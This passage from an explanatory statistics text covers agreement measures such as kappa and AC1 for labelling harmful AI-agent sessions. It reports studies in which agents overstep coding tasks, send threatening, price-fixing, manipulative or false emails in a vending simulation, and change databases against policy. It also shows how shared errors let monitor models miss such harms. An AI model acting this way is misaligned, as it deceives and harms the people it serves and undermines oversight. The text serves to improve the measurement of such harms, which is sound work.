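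Researchers often enrich their samples because a random sample may contain too few harms to study. But the resulting kappa measures the annotators' agreement on that mix of sessions. Two-thirds of the tasks in the SEAM audit were harmful by design, so its kappa of 0.90 would not apply to ordinary use even if the annotators worked just as well there. Enrichment can also lower kappa if a company selects borderline sessions, because its annotators will probably disagree about them more often than about typical harmful sessions.

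If the company knows how likely each session was to enter the sample, it can weight the sessions to restore the original mix and calculate kappa from the weighted data. In the enriched sample above, each harmless session stands for 49 in deployment. Only about 4 of the 40 disagreements are on harmless sessions, but after weighting they account for about 196 of roughly 230. The reweighted kappa would be close to 0.57 on average, but it would depend heavily on whether the sample contained two disagreements on harmless sessions or six. Labeling a larger random sample of the harmless sessions as well would be safer.

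### PABAK, AC1 and the dispute over chance

Some statisticians think the problem lies in kappa's idea of chance, and have proposed coefficients that stay high when agreement is high. One is PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. It fixes expected agreement at 0.5, as if each annotator tossed a fair coin for every session:

$$\text{PABAK} = \frac{p_o - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2p_o - 1$$

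PABAK is 0.976 on the worked table, equal to the kappa of a balanced sample with the same observed agreement. It is easy to calculate and doesn't change with prevalence if observed agreement stays the same. But observed agreement usually does change with prevalence, and PABAK contains no information beyond it. For the annotators who catch 90% of harms, PABAK is 0.95 on the 10,000 sessions, but their actual kappa on a balanced sample is 0.80.

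The other main alternative is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet introduced in the early 2000s. It has the same form as kappa, with a different value for expected agreement:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - 2p(1-p)}{1 - 2p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is again the average rate of harmful labels. On the worked table, expected agreement is 2 × 0.021 × 0.979 = 0.041 and AC1 is 0.987.

Vach and Gerke (2023) explain Gwet's reasoning in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. He assumes that annotators are certain about some items and guess the rest by tossing a fair coin. Agreement counts as chance only when at least one annotator guessed, and annotators will agree in half of those cases. Nobody can observe how often annotators guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the two labels, as $4p(1-p)$. For the worked table, this gives an estimate of guessing on 8.2% of sessions, and half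 of that is the 4.1% expected agreement.

The case for AC1 is that kappa's model of chance is implausible for careful annotators. If two people read a session in which an agent correctly formats a spreadsheet, they both call it harmless because it is. But kappa's formula sets the chance level at 95.9%, as if nearly all their agreement on such sessions could have been luck. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a 2017 paper, reports that Gwet attributed the paradox to this way of calculating expected agreement. AC1's chance level cannot exceed 50%. Menzner and Leidner also cite simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

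AC1 has become popular. Vach and Gerke count 3 citations of Gwet's main paper on it in 2010 and 160 in 2021. They attribute part of the growth to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which used diagnostic interviews with 67 patients and had Gwet as a co-author.

The main objection to AC1 is that it can be close to 1 even when the annotators' labels are unrelated. Suppose two annotators each mark 2% of sessions harmful entirely at random. They will agree on 96.1% of sessions, almost always because both said "harmless", and AC1 will be 0.96. Vach and Gerke trace this to AC1's chance term, $2p(1-p)$, which is the probability that two annotators disagree if they label independently and both use "harmful" at the rate $p$. So AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for the same observed agreement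 it rises as one label becomes rarer.

They also give an example in which two annotators each label 90% of items positive and agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement those rates allow. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

A defender of AC1 could correctly point out that real annotators don't mark sessions at random, and that two people who call 98% of sessions harmless do agree about most of what they read. But agreement about which sessions are harmful matters most for a harm estimate. Without it, the harmful labels may be worthless, even if the annotators agree that most sessions are harmless. The next table compares the coefficients for the worked table, for two annotators who each mark 6 sessions as harmful but have none in common, and for the two random annotators.

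| Coefficient | Worked table | 98.8% agreement, no shared harmful session | Random labels at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.961 |
| Positive agreement | 0.714 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.708 | −0.006 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| AC1 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.959 |

AC1 is slightly higher when the annotators have no harmful labels in common than when they have 15 in common, because AC1 depends almost entirely on observed agreement when harm is rare. Observed agreement varies little from sample to sample, which also gives AC1 the stability that its supporters value. Its confidence interval is therefore narrow even if the sample contains hardly any evidence about harmful sessions.

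For labels that will be used to estimate a harm rate, kappa and positive agreement are therefore more useful than AC1 or PABAK. Gwet's supporters are right, though, that a kappa near zero may only mean that the sample had too few harms. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could have a separate use, with its own scale of interpretation. Menzner and Leidner treat the coefficients as answers to different questions. They advise researchers to choose a main coefficient in advance and to report observed agreement, the rate of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. Choosing in advance matters because researchers can nearly always find a coefficient above 0.9 when harms are rare. Publishing the four counts in the table is even better, because readers can then calculate any coefficient they prefer.

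### High agreement and low kappa in three studies

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents overstep their tasks. The researchers used language models to label two kinds of violation: unnecessary changes to the computing environment, such as installing packages, and wasteful use of resources, such as repeating a failed command. To check the models' labels, they had three people label 200 sessions and used the majority label as the reference.

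| Model | Environment: agreement | Environment: kappa | Resources: agreement | Resources: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5% | −0.01 | 93.5% | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.0% | −0.01 | 48.0% | 0.01 |

Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas largely to the prevalence paradox, because violations were rare. For each kind of violation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with the human majority on only 4 of 200 sessions, yet kappa was negative. Kappa would have been positive if the two had agreed on even one violation, so they agreed on none. Each must also have flagged at least one session that the other did not, so the human majority found between one and three violations of each kind.

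By the same arithmetic, Gemini-3-Flash flagged 12 to 14 sessions for changes to the environment, and the human majority confirmed none of them. AC1 would have been 0.92. DeepSeek flagged more than 100 sessions for wasted resources, while the people flagged at most three, so its 48% agreement there isn't a case of high agreement and low kappa.

The sample has too few real violations to show whether any of the models would usually catch one, but it does raise serious doubt about the violations they report. Do and colleagues chose Gemini-3-Flash as their main judge because it had the highest average agreement across all four kinds of label. They used it to measure violation rates, which reached 53% for environment changes in one setting. The 92.5% agreement gives those rates very little support because it comes entirely from sessions that both sides considered free of violations.

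In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five language models decide whether each of 6,675 harmful prompts asked for working code or for knowledge. These labels describe requests rather than an agent's actions, but they show the paradox in another form. In four of the eight source collections, more than 99% of the majority labels were "code". Average pairwise agreement between models in these collections ranged from 85.0% to 98.9%, but Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.081 to −0.006.

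RedCode, the collection with the lowest of these kappas, contained 160 prompts. The five models agreed unanimously on 100 and split four to one in favour of "code" on the other 60. No prompt had two dissenters, although chance would have produced about eight such prompts at this rate of dissent. We can't use such occasional dissent to identify which prompts differ from the rest, so kappa is near zero. The low kappa is fairly harmless here, because all 160 prompts probably do ask for code.

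Young and Moody recommend average agreement as the measure of reliability for such uniform collections, and report it alongside kappa. Reporting both is sensible, but RedCode's average agreement of 85.0% is slightly below the 86.1% expected by chance at the same rates, so it is not good evidence of reliability either. Only the mixed collections can show whether the models can tell code from knowledge, and kappa there ranged from 0.664 to 0.910. The overall kappa of 0.767 (interval 0.755 to 0.777) depends partly on how many prompts came from each collection.

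Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to find and summarise Reddit posts about harms from AI. Two researchers checked samples of its work. Their kappas were low because nearly all the summaries were good. Rowe and colleagues therefore relied on observed agreement and AC1 to conclude that the checks were reliable.

| Check | Items | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
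|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the post about an AI harm? | 100 | 90.0% | 0.783 | 0.815 |
| Is the harm in the summary present in the post? | 100 | 92.0% | 0.292 | 0.910 |
| Does the summary include the main harm? | 100 | 93.0% | 0.190 | 0.923 |
| How severe does the author consider the harm? | 8 | 87.5% | 0.000 | 0.858 |

Kappa and AC1 are close in the first row because the researchers built a balanced sample of 50 posts that the model had flagged and 50 that it had not. The model flagged about one post in ten in the whole collection, so neither coefficient would necessarily apply to it. In the last row, one researcher gave the same answer for all eight items, which is a risk with small samples and makes kappa zero however often the other researcher agreed.

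The completeness results in the third row fit only one set of counts, in which both researchers thought that one summary left out the main harm and they disagreed about seven others. For the check in the second row, they agreed that two summaries were faulty and disagreed about eight. So the high AC1 values reflect agreement about good summaries, but the researchers had trouble agreeing on which ones were faulty.

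Rowe and colleagues' main conclusion still holds, because even if all seven disputed summaries were incomplete, 92 of the 100 would be complete. But if the labels marked harmful sessions instead of incomplete summaries, the harm rate in the sample could be anywhere from 1% to 8%, and readers could not tell this from an AC1 of 0.923.

### Conventional names and cut-offs

Researchers often describe a kappa with a word from a scale that the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977.

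| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary but thought them useful as a guide, according to the 2020 paper *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. They did not derive the boundaries from any study of how much error is acceptable for different uses.

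Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts, and proposed stricter limits. In his textbook *Content Analysis*, he advised researchers to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.800 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.800. These limits are also conventions, and he thought the standard should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be.

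Agreement in the worked table looks better under Landis and Koch's convention than under Krippendorff's. Landis and Koch would call its kappa of 0.708 "substantial", while Krippendorff would draw only tentative conclusions from its alpha of 0.708. The interval from 0.53 to 0.85 extends from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale, and from below Krippendorff's lower limit to above his upper one.

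Landis and Koch wrote their scale for kappa. Vach and Gerke reject its use for AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a 2025 review. If two annotators each marked 2% of sessions harmful at random, their AC1 would count as "almost perfect" agreement on that scale.

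## What an agreement score implies about labelling errors

Kappa measures how well two annotators' labels agree with each other, not with the truth. To estimate the number of errors from kappa, an analyst has to assume something about how annotators make them. The simplest assumption is that both annotators have the same sensitivity and specificity and that their errors are independent given the truth. Independence means that if one annotator misses a harmful session, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it, and likewise for false alarms on harmless sessions.

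### The formula linking kappa to accuracy

Let $t$ be the true rate, $p$ the apparent rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. Each annotator marks a session harmful with probability

$$p = t\,Se + (1-t)(1-Sp)$$

and, if their errors are independent, both mark it harmful with probability

$$t\,Se^2 + (1-t)(1-Sp)^2$$

Two people labelling at random would both choose "harmful" with probability $p^2$. Subtracting this leaves $t(1-t)(Se+Sp-1)^2$, which is how far joint harmful labels exceed the chance level. The most they could exceed it by is $p - p^2$, when the annotators always agree. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

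$$\kappa = \frac{t(1-t)(Se+Sp-1)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

*Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (Kraemer, 1979) gives this formula in different notation. For the two annotators in the invented example, with 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity and a true rate of 2%, the formula gives a κ of 0.0196 × 0.89² / (0.0278 × 0.9722), or 0.57.

The term $Se+Sp-1$ measures accuracy, from 0 for an annotator who labels at random to 1 for a perfect one. But kappa also depends on the true rate, so the prevalence paradox can affect even very accurate annotators. In an example by Kraemer, sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, which she thought few medical tests could beat, but kappa is only 0.448 because just 5% of patients have the condition. Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, therefore recommend measuring agreement in a population where the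 trait is about as common as it will be when the labels are used. They accept that kappa can indicate validity in some circumstances, but warn that the annotators' errors may not be independent.

### Bounds on the true rate

The company can calculate kappa and $p$ from the labels, but that gives only two equations, which can't determine the three unknowns $t$, $Se$ and $Sp$. Suppose two annotators each mark 200 of 10,000 sessions harmful, so $p$ is 2%, and their kappa is 0.70. They agree that about 141 sessions are harmful, and each marks about 59 more that the other considers harmless. At least three different situations would be expected to produce these counts.

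| True rate | Truly harmful | Missed by each annotator | False alarms by each annotator | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 141 | 0 | 59 | 100% | 99.4% |
| 2.0% | 200 | 32 | 32 | 84% | 99.7% |
| 2.8% | 283 | 83 | 0 | 71% | 100% |

The first and last rows are the extremes. To see why, write $J$ for $Se+Sp-1$ and assume it is positive, meaning that the annotators do better than chance. Rearranging the equation for $p$ gives the two error rates:

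$$1-Sp = p - tJ, \qquad 1-Se = (1-p) - (1-t)J$$

An error rate can't be negative, so $tJ \le p$ and $(1-t)J \le 1-p$. Squaring both inequalities and replacing $J^2$ with $\kappa p(1-p)/(t(1-t))$, from the formula for kappa, gives

$$\kappa \times \frac{p}{1-p} \;\le\; \frac{t}{1-t} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The true odds of harm therefore lie between kappa times the apparent odds and the apparent odds divided by kappa. With $p$ = 2% and kappa = 0.70, the apparent odds are 0.0204, the true odds are between 0.0143 and 0.0292, and the true rate is between 1.4% and 2.8%. At $500 per harmful session and a million sessions a year, the expected annual loss could range from $7.0 million to $14.2 million.

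The upper limit on the odds is $1/\kappa^2$ times the lower one. The limits differ by a factor of about 1.2 when kappa is 0.9, 2 when it is 0.7 and 4 when it is 0.5.

Sampling error makes the range wider. In the worked table of 1,000 sessions, $p$ averaged 2.1% and kappa was 0.708, which gives a true rate between 1.5% and 2.9%. But the interval for kappa extended down to about 0.53, where the range is 1.1% to 3.9% before allowing for uncertainty in $p$.

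More evidence about one kind of error can narrow the range. If the company checked every harmful label against its databases and found no false alarms, specificity would be 100% and only the last row of the table would remain possible. The estimate of 283 harmful sessions is then 200 × 200 / 141. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population from the number of marked animals they catch again. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) describes its use in breast cancer screening, where mammography and physical examination replace the two catches.

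### Random and systematic disagreement

The formula treats the annotators' errors as random within each class of session, but real errors often have a pattern. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed why this matters for training classifiers. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest.

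Random mistakes had little effect on what the network learned. Its test score was lower than its accuracy on the correct labels, because some correct predictions were counted as failures against corrupted labels. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its test score could be misleadingly high. This could happen even with a kappa above 0.8 if the features were only weakly related to the correct labels. Reidsma and Carletta conclude that no single cut-off can guarantee that labels are good enough, and that researchers should look for patterns in the disagreements.

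Random errors matter more when the aim is to estimate the rate of a rare harm. If an annotator randomly gives the wrong label to 1% of the 10,000 sessions in the invented example, the count loses about 2 of the 200 harmful sessions and gains about 98 harmless ones. The apparent rate is then 2.96% instead of 2%, and collecting more sessions won't bring it down. Two annotators who made such errors independently would have a kappa of 0.66.

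Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns by taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether their labels are related. This could work for severity grades or types of harm, but not for a choice between harmful and harmless, because the two labels on a disputed session are always opposites. For such labels, it is more useful to check who marked the disputed sessions harmful and what those sessions have in common. If one annotator was responsible for nearly all the extra harmful labels, and most of those sessions involved installing a package, the two probably disagree about a rule. Analysing disagreements cannot reveal a mistake that both annotators made.

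### When annotators share their errors

Suppose the record shows no sign of harm in half of the 200 harmful sessions. For example, an agent might have sent a customer's data to the wrong address through a tool that logged only "done". Both annotators catch all 100 visible harms, miss the other 100 and raise no false alarms. They agree on every session, so kappa is 1. The bounds then allow for no labelling error and put the true rate at exactly 1%, although it is 2%.

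The bounds fail because the annotators' errors are no longer independent. Each annotator has a sensitivity of 50%, and if they had missed harms independently, the formula would give a kappa of 0.49. Allowing for shared errors adds two terms:

$$\kappa = \frac{t(1-t)(Se+Sp-1)^2 + t\,c_1 + (1-t)\,c_0}{p(1-p)}$$

Here $c_1$ is the covariance between the two annotators' labels among truly harmful sessions, and $c_0$ is the covariance among truly harmless ones. Both are zero when errors are independent. In this example $c_1$ is 0.25, so the accuracy term is 0.0049 and the shared misses contribute 0.0050. Slightly more than half of the perfect kappa comes from both annotators missing the same harmful sessions. The labels alone can't show how much of a kappa comes from each term.

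Annotators can make the same errors because they all lack the same evidence. A log may omit a tool's outputs, or researchers may shorten long sessions before anyone reads them. A flawed codebook can also cause shared errors. In the earlier example, the codebook excluded files that somebody later restored, so both annotators left out the same 60 harms by following the rules correctly.

Shared training can also produce shared errors. Walter and Irwig expect clinicians with similar training to misclassify the same patients in similar ways. Two engineers who have learned to treat a certain command as routine may both miss a case where it deleted something important.

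Even annotators with nothing in common will share some errors if some sessions are harder to judge than others. Suppose two annotators always catch 100 of the 200 harmful sessions, and each has a 20% chance of missing any of the other 100. Each misses 20 on average, for an overall sensitivity of 90%. If their errors were independent at that sensitivity, they would both miss the same 2 sessions on average, but here they both miss 4. This departure from independence is small, but it probably occurs in nearly every collection, since few contain only equally difficult sessions.

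### Correlated errors between language models

Language models used as annotators may share errors because they learned from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. In a larger collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. Replacing the annotators with better models may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to detect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found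 that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

These figures don't apply directly to harm labels. When the only choices are harmful and harmless, two annotators who both mislabel a session always agree. The error rate implied by an agreement score therefore depends on how often annotators mislabel the same sessions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labelled. Treating the majority of the 100 people as correct, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ members with average correlation $\bar\phi$ gives

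$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. If they had made their errors independently, they would have been right on about 99.99%.

Many of the pairs were ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy, when difficulty was measured by how much the people disagreed. Kohli also found an effective panel size of 2.0 on a different task, which was to choose the better of two answers.

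In the invented example, a correlation of 0.39 between the two annotators' errors, among both harmful and harmless sessions, would be enough to invalidate the bounds. The number of harmful sessions that both annotators miss would rise from 2 to about 9. Kappa would rise from 0.57 to 0.74, even though each annotator would still have 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The bounds would then run from 2.1% to 3.7%, which excludes the true rate of 2%.

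Choosing models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

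The explanation is that shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two annotators miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the harmful sessions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Gorbett and colleagues apply this equation to false claims that two models both accept. Using a less similar model can reduce $\rho$, but the total may not fall if that model is also less accurate.

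People may share fewer errors than models do, although the evidence is indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions. It cites earlier work that typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those people were answering different questions. None of these studies involved labelling harm in agent sessions, so the correlations could differ for that task.

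Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues tested each model on a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It can't catch a mistake that the models make consistently. If two models miss a harm, both will label the session harmless and reject the claim that it was harmful, so the check will find no contradiction.

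### What a third annotator or a latent-class model adds

If errors are independent, a third annotator can supply the missing equation. Suppose the third annotator is as accurate as the other two. In the three situations in the table above, the expected number of sessions that all three mark harmful would be 141, 119 and 100, for true rates of 1.4%, 2.0% and 2.8% respectively. Given enough sessions, the company could then tell the situations apart.

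Three annotators are also enough if their error rates differ. Walter and Irwig count $2R+1$ unknowns for $R$ annotators, which are the true rate and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity. The annotators' labels can combine in $2^R$ ways, which gives $2^R-1$ independent counts. Two annotators therefore give three counts for five unknowns, while three annotators give seven of each.

A latent-class model estimates these unknowns by treating the truth as a hidden class to which each session belongs. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a widely used way to fit one:

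1. Make a first guess at which sessions are harmful, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate the harm rate and each annotator's error rates as if the guess were correct.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each session is harmful, giving more weight to more accurate annotators.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, using the probabilities as the new guess, until the estimates stop changing.

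Walter and Irwig fitted such a model to the judgments of three radiologists who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining of the lungs. They estimated that 5.4% of the men had it and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases. The standard error of the 5.4% was 2.3 percentage points, so a true rate of 2% or 9% was also plausible. When a condition is uncommon, even a large sample contains few cases from which to estimate sensitivity.

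Two annotators can be enough to estimate error rates if they label two groups of sessions with different harm rates. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter proposed this design in 1980. It has six unknowns (a harm rate for each group and two error rates for each annotator), and the two groups supply six independent counts. Each annotator's error rates must be the same in both groups. That assumption could be reasonable for sessions from two similar offices, but it would be doubtful for coding sessions and shopping sessions, where the harms look different.

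Both designs still assume that annotators' errors are independent given the true label. If three annotators all miss the 100 invisible harms and make no other mistakes, the model will estimate a true rate of 1% and perfect accuracy for each annotator. Adding more annotators who read the same records would not change this. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived explicit formulas for the estimates from three tests and concluded that the estimates have no basis when independence fails.

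Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, explains why the estimates tend to be too favourable. The model fits whatever hidden grouping best explains the pattern of agreement, which may not be the grouping the researchers care about. In one example, 954 university graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a poor grade. The model estimated that the first question missed 2.1% of those who had, but university records showed that it missed 26.2%. People who forgot or concealed a poor grade probably did so however the question was worded.

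More elaborate models allow errors to be correlated, but researchers have to specify how. With four or more annotators, they can test whether the labels fit the assumption of independence, although Walter and Irwig warn that the test may have little power. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Paul Albert and Lori Dodd found that different assumptions about the correlation can lead to different estimated error rates, and that researchers can seldom tell from the data which assumption is right. Albert and Dodd also found that reference labels for a small percentage of cases made the estimates much less sensitive to the assumption.

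A senior reviewer who made those reference labels by rereading the same incomplete record would miss the same 100 harms. Checking the customer's account or the affected database might reveal them, but only if the check also includes sessions that every annotator marked harmless, because those sessions contain the harms they all missed.

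## Cases where reviewers agreed and the estimate was still unreliable

In three 2026 studies of agent behaviour, researchers reported reassuring agreement figures and published enough detail to show problems that those figures did not measure. The figures were sound, and the problems came from repeating a measurement instead of validating it, checking labels only in easy cases, and giving every reviewer the same incomplete evidence.

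### Repetition mistaken for validation: the Vending-Bench Arena emails

Vending-Bench Arena is a simulation in which language-model agents, usually four at a time, run competing vending-machine businesses at one location for a simulated year. They set prices, buy stock and can email each other. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 of these emails, from 20 runs and 13 models, in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, an attempt to fix retail prices, manipulation or a false factual claim, whether or not the sender later acted on it.

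Claude Sonnet 4.6 first applied a codebook to the text of each email. It then extracted factual claims, such as a claim to have sent a payment, and code compared them with the simulator's log. An email with a false claim was labelled misaligned even if it had passed the first stage. The two stages together flagged 325 emails, or 12.6% (95% interval 8.9% to 16.6%).

Li and colleagues tested the first stage by running it twice on 200 emails, with slightly different randomness settings for the model's output. The two runs agreed on all 200, for a kappa of 1.00, above the minimum of 0.70 the researchers had set in advance. But a model that misses some kind of manipulation will usually miss it again when given the same email and instructions. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the test a consistency check and not independent validation.

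They also repeated the whole process with models from two other companies. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same label as Claude to 93.3% of emails, and GPT-5.6 Terra to 94.0%. Most of these were emails that both models considered harmless. Positive agreement with Claude was 72.6% for Gemini and 74.5% for GPT, and the counts of flagged emails imply kappas of about 0.69 and 0.71. All three models flagged 192 emails and at least one flagged 428, so the rate is 7.4% if all three have to agree and 16.6% if one is enough.

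The only comparison with a person's labels used 50 emails. The researcher who wrote the codebook labelled them from the text alone. Li and colleagues report that the first stage matched 92.0% of these labels, with a sensitivity of 0.571 and a specificity of 0.977. Those figures can only mean that it flagged 4 of the 7 emails the researcher labelled positive and 1 of the other 43.

| | Researcher: misaligned | Researcher: not misaligned | Total |
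|---|---|---|---|
| First stage: misaligned | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| First stage: not misaligned | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Total | 7 | 43 | 50 |

The sensitivity was therefore estimated from only seven emails, of which the first stage caught four. Its exact 95% interval is 18% to 90%. After Li and colleagues corrected for the measured error rates, the adjusted rate was 18.7%, with an interval from 6.7% to 55.7%. If the first stage had caught one more of the seven emails, the adjusted rate would have been 14.8%, and if it had caught one fewer, 25.3%.

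The adjustment also covers only the first stage. The codebook told annotators to leave any claim that needed outside data to the second stage, where the log checks flagged nine of the validation emails under at least one of the three models. In every case the falsehood was visible only in the log, so the researcher's 50 labels can't be used to check whether those additions were right. Yet the 18.7% comes from correcting the full 12.6%, which includes such additions. The first stage alone presumably flagged fewer emails. If it flagged only the 114 that ended up as threats, collusion or manipulation, the correction would give 3.8%. The 18.7% is better read as a sign of how little can be learned from 50 labels than as an improved estimate.

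Gemini and GPT gave exactly the same first-level labels as Claude on the 50 emails. All three models missed the same three emails and raised the same false alarm, so models from different companies agreed perfectly even on the four emails they apparently got wrong. The researcher may also have been wrong about some of the four. Li and colleagues describe the comparison as evidence that the model follows the codebook, not as a test against an independent gold standard.

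Li and colleagues have a better defence of their broader findings. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 runs, and in 17 of them even when false claims are excluded. The ranking of the 13 models by misalignment rate also changed little when another company's model did the labelling. Li and colleagues argue that the 12.6% is more likely to be too low than too high, because a model that fails to extract a claim can only miss a falsehood, and because the simulator keeps no log of product transfers, so claims about them can't be checked against one. This is a good argument about misses, but it doesn't address false alarms. If the first stage wrongly flags one harmless email in 43, about 50 of the 325 flagged emails are false alarms.

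The definition of misalignment affects the estimated rate as much as the errors do. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, but the agents' recorded reasoning almost never confirmed that they intended to deceive. Excluding the false claims that the researchers audited but did not confirm as intentional lowers the rate to 7.5%. An analyst estimating the rate of deliberate misconduct would need that figure or a lower one, although Li and colleagues had only summaries of the agents' reasoning and so probably missed some intentional deception.

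*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows that a highly consistent judge can still be inaccurate. Im ran 2,160 sessions of tau2-bench, in which agents handle customer requests for a simulated airline and a shop. A language model judged each session twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Its verdict matched the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2% of sessions. Nearly all the disagreements came from the model passing sessions that the benchmark failed, which it did in 929 of 1,007 cases.

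The benchmark's scoring can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 sessions themselves. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed the database when company policy required it to refuse, for example by cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed all 11 when it read a shortened transcript and 10 when it read the full one. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred, although somebody has to specify which kinds of request call for a change. The strongest judge passed 6 of the 11. When Im gave it the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 sessions that the annotators considered entirely correct.

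Other researchers also report repeated passes by the same judge as agreement. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tests whether persistent agents break rules at work, had one judge read 21 runs twice, with kappas from 0.62 to 1.00. Using several models as judges is better, but the choice of models matters. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other about where a run had gone wrong far more often than they agreed with older models. The paper concludes that agreement between judges overstates reliability unless it is calculated across model lineages. The 50 Vending-Bench emails suggest that even agreement between models from different companies can be misleading.

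### Agreement measured on easy items: recovery in AppWorld

Trofimov and Novikov, who studied how agents recover from partly executed code, started with weaker agreement and did more to check it. Two language models labelled their 200 cases without knowing which agent had produced each one, and agreed with a kappa of 0.63.

Trofimov and Novikov also report a kappa of 0.95 between these labels and the labels one of them gave 60 cases in a blind review, but all 60 came from the 161 cases on which the models had agreed throughout. They say so openly, but a reader who remembers only the 0.95 will think the labels are more reliable than the check can show.

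In the invented example, the two annotators agree on about 9,770 sessions, and both are wrong on only about three of those. An expert who checked a random sample of the agreed sessions would probably find no mistakes, however many there were in the other 230.

The kappa and the number of disagreements imply that both models labeled roughly 44 of the 200 AppWorld cases harmful, while they disagreed on 31. Depending on how those disagreements were resolved, the share of harmful cases could have been from about 22% to 38%.

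The researchers settled these disputes by consulting the databases, which were better evidence than the digests the models had read. This gives the final labels more support than either kappa does. But nobody independently labelled the disputed cases a second time, so we don't know whether another careful person with the same databases would have resolved them the same way. The researchers could have tested this with little extra work by adding the 31 cases to the blind check and reporting them separately from the easier ones.

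The blind check found one mismatch in 60, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9% in the agreed cases, or some 14 of the 161.

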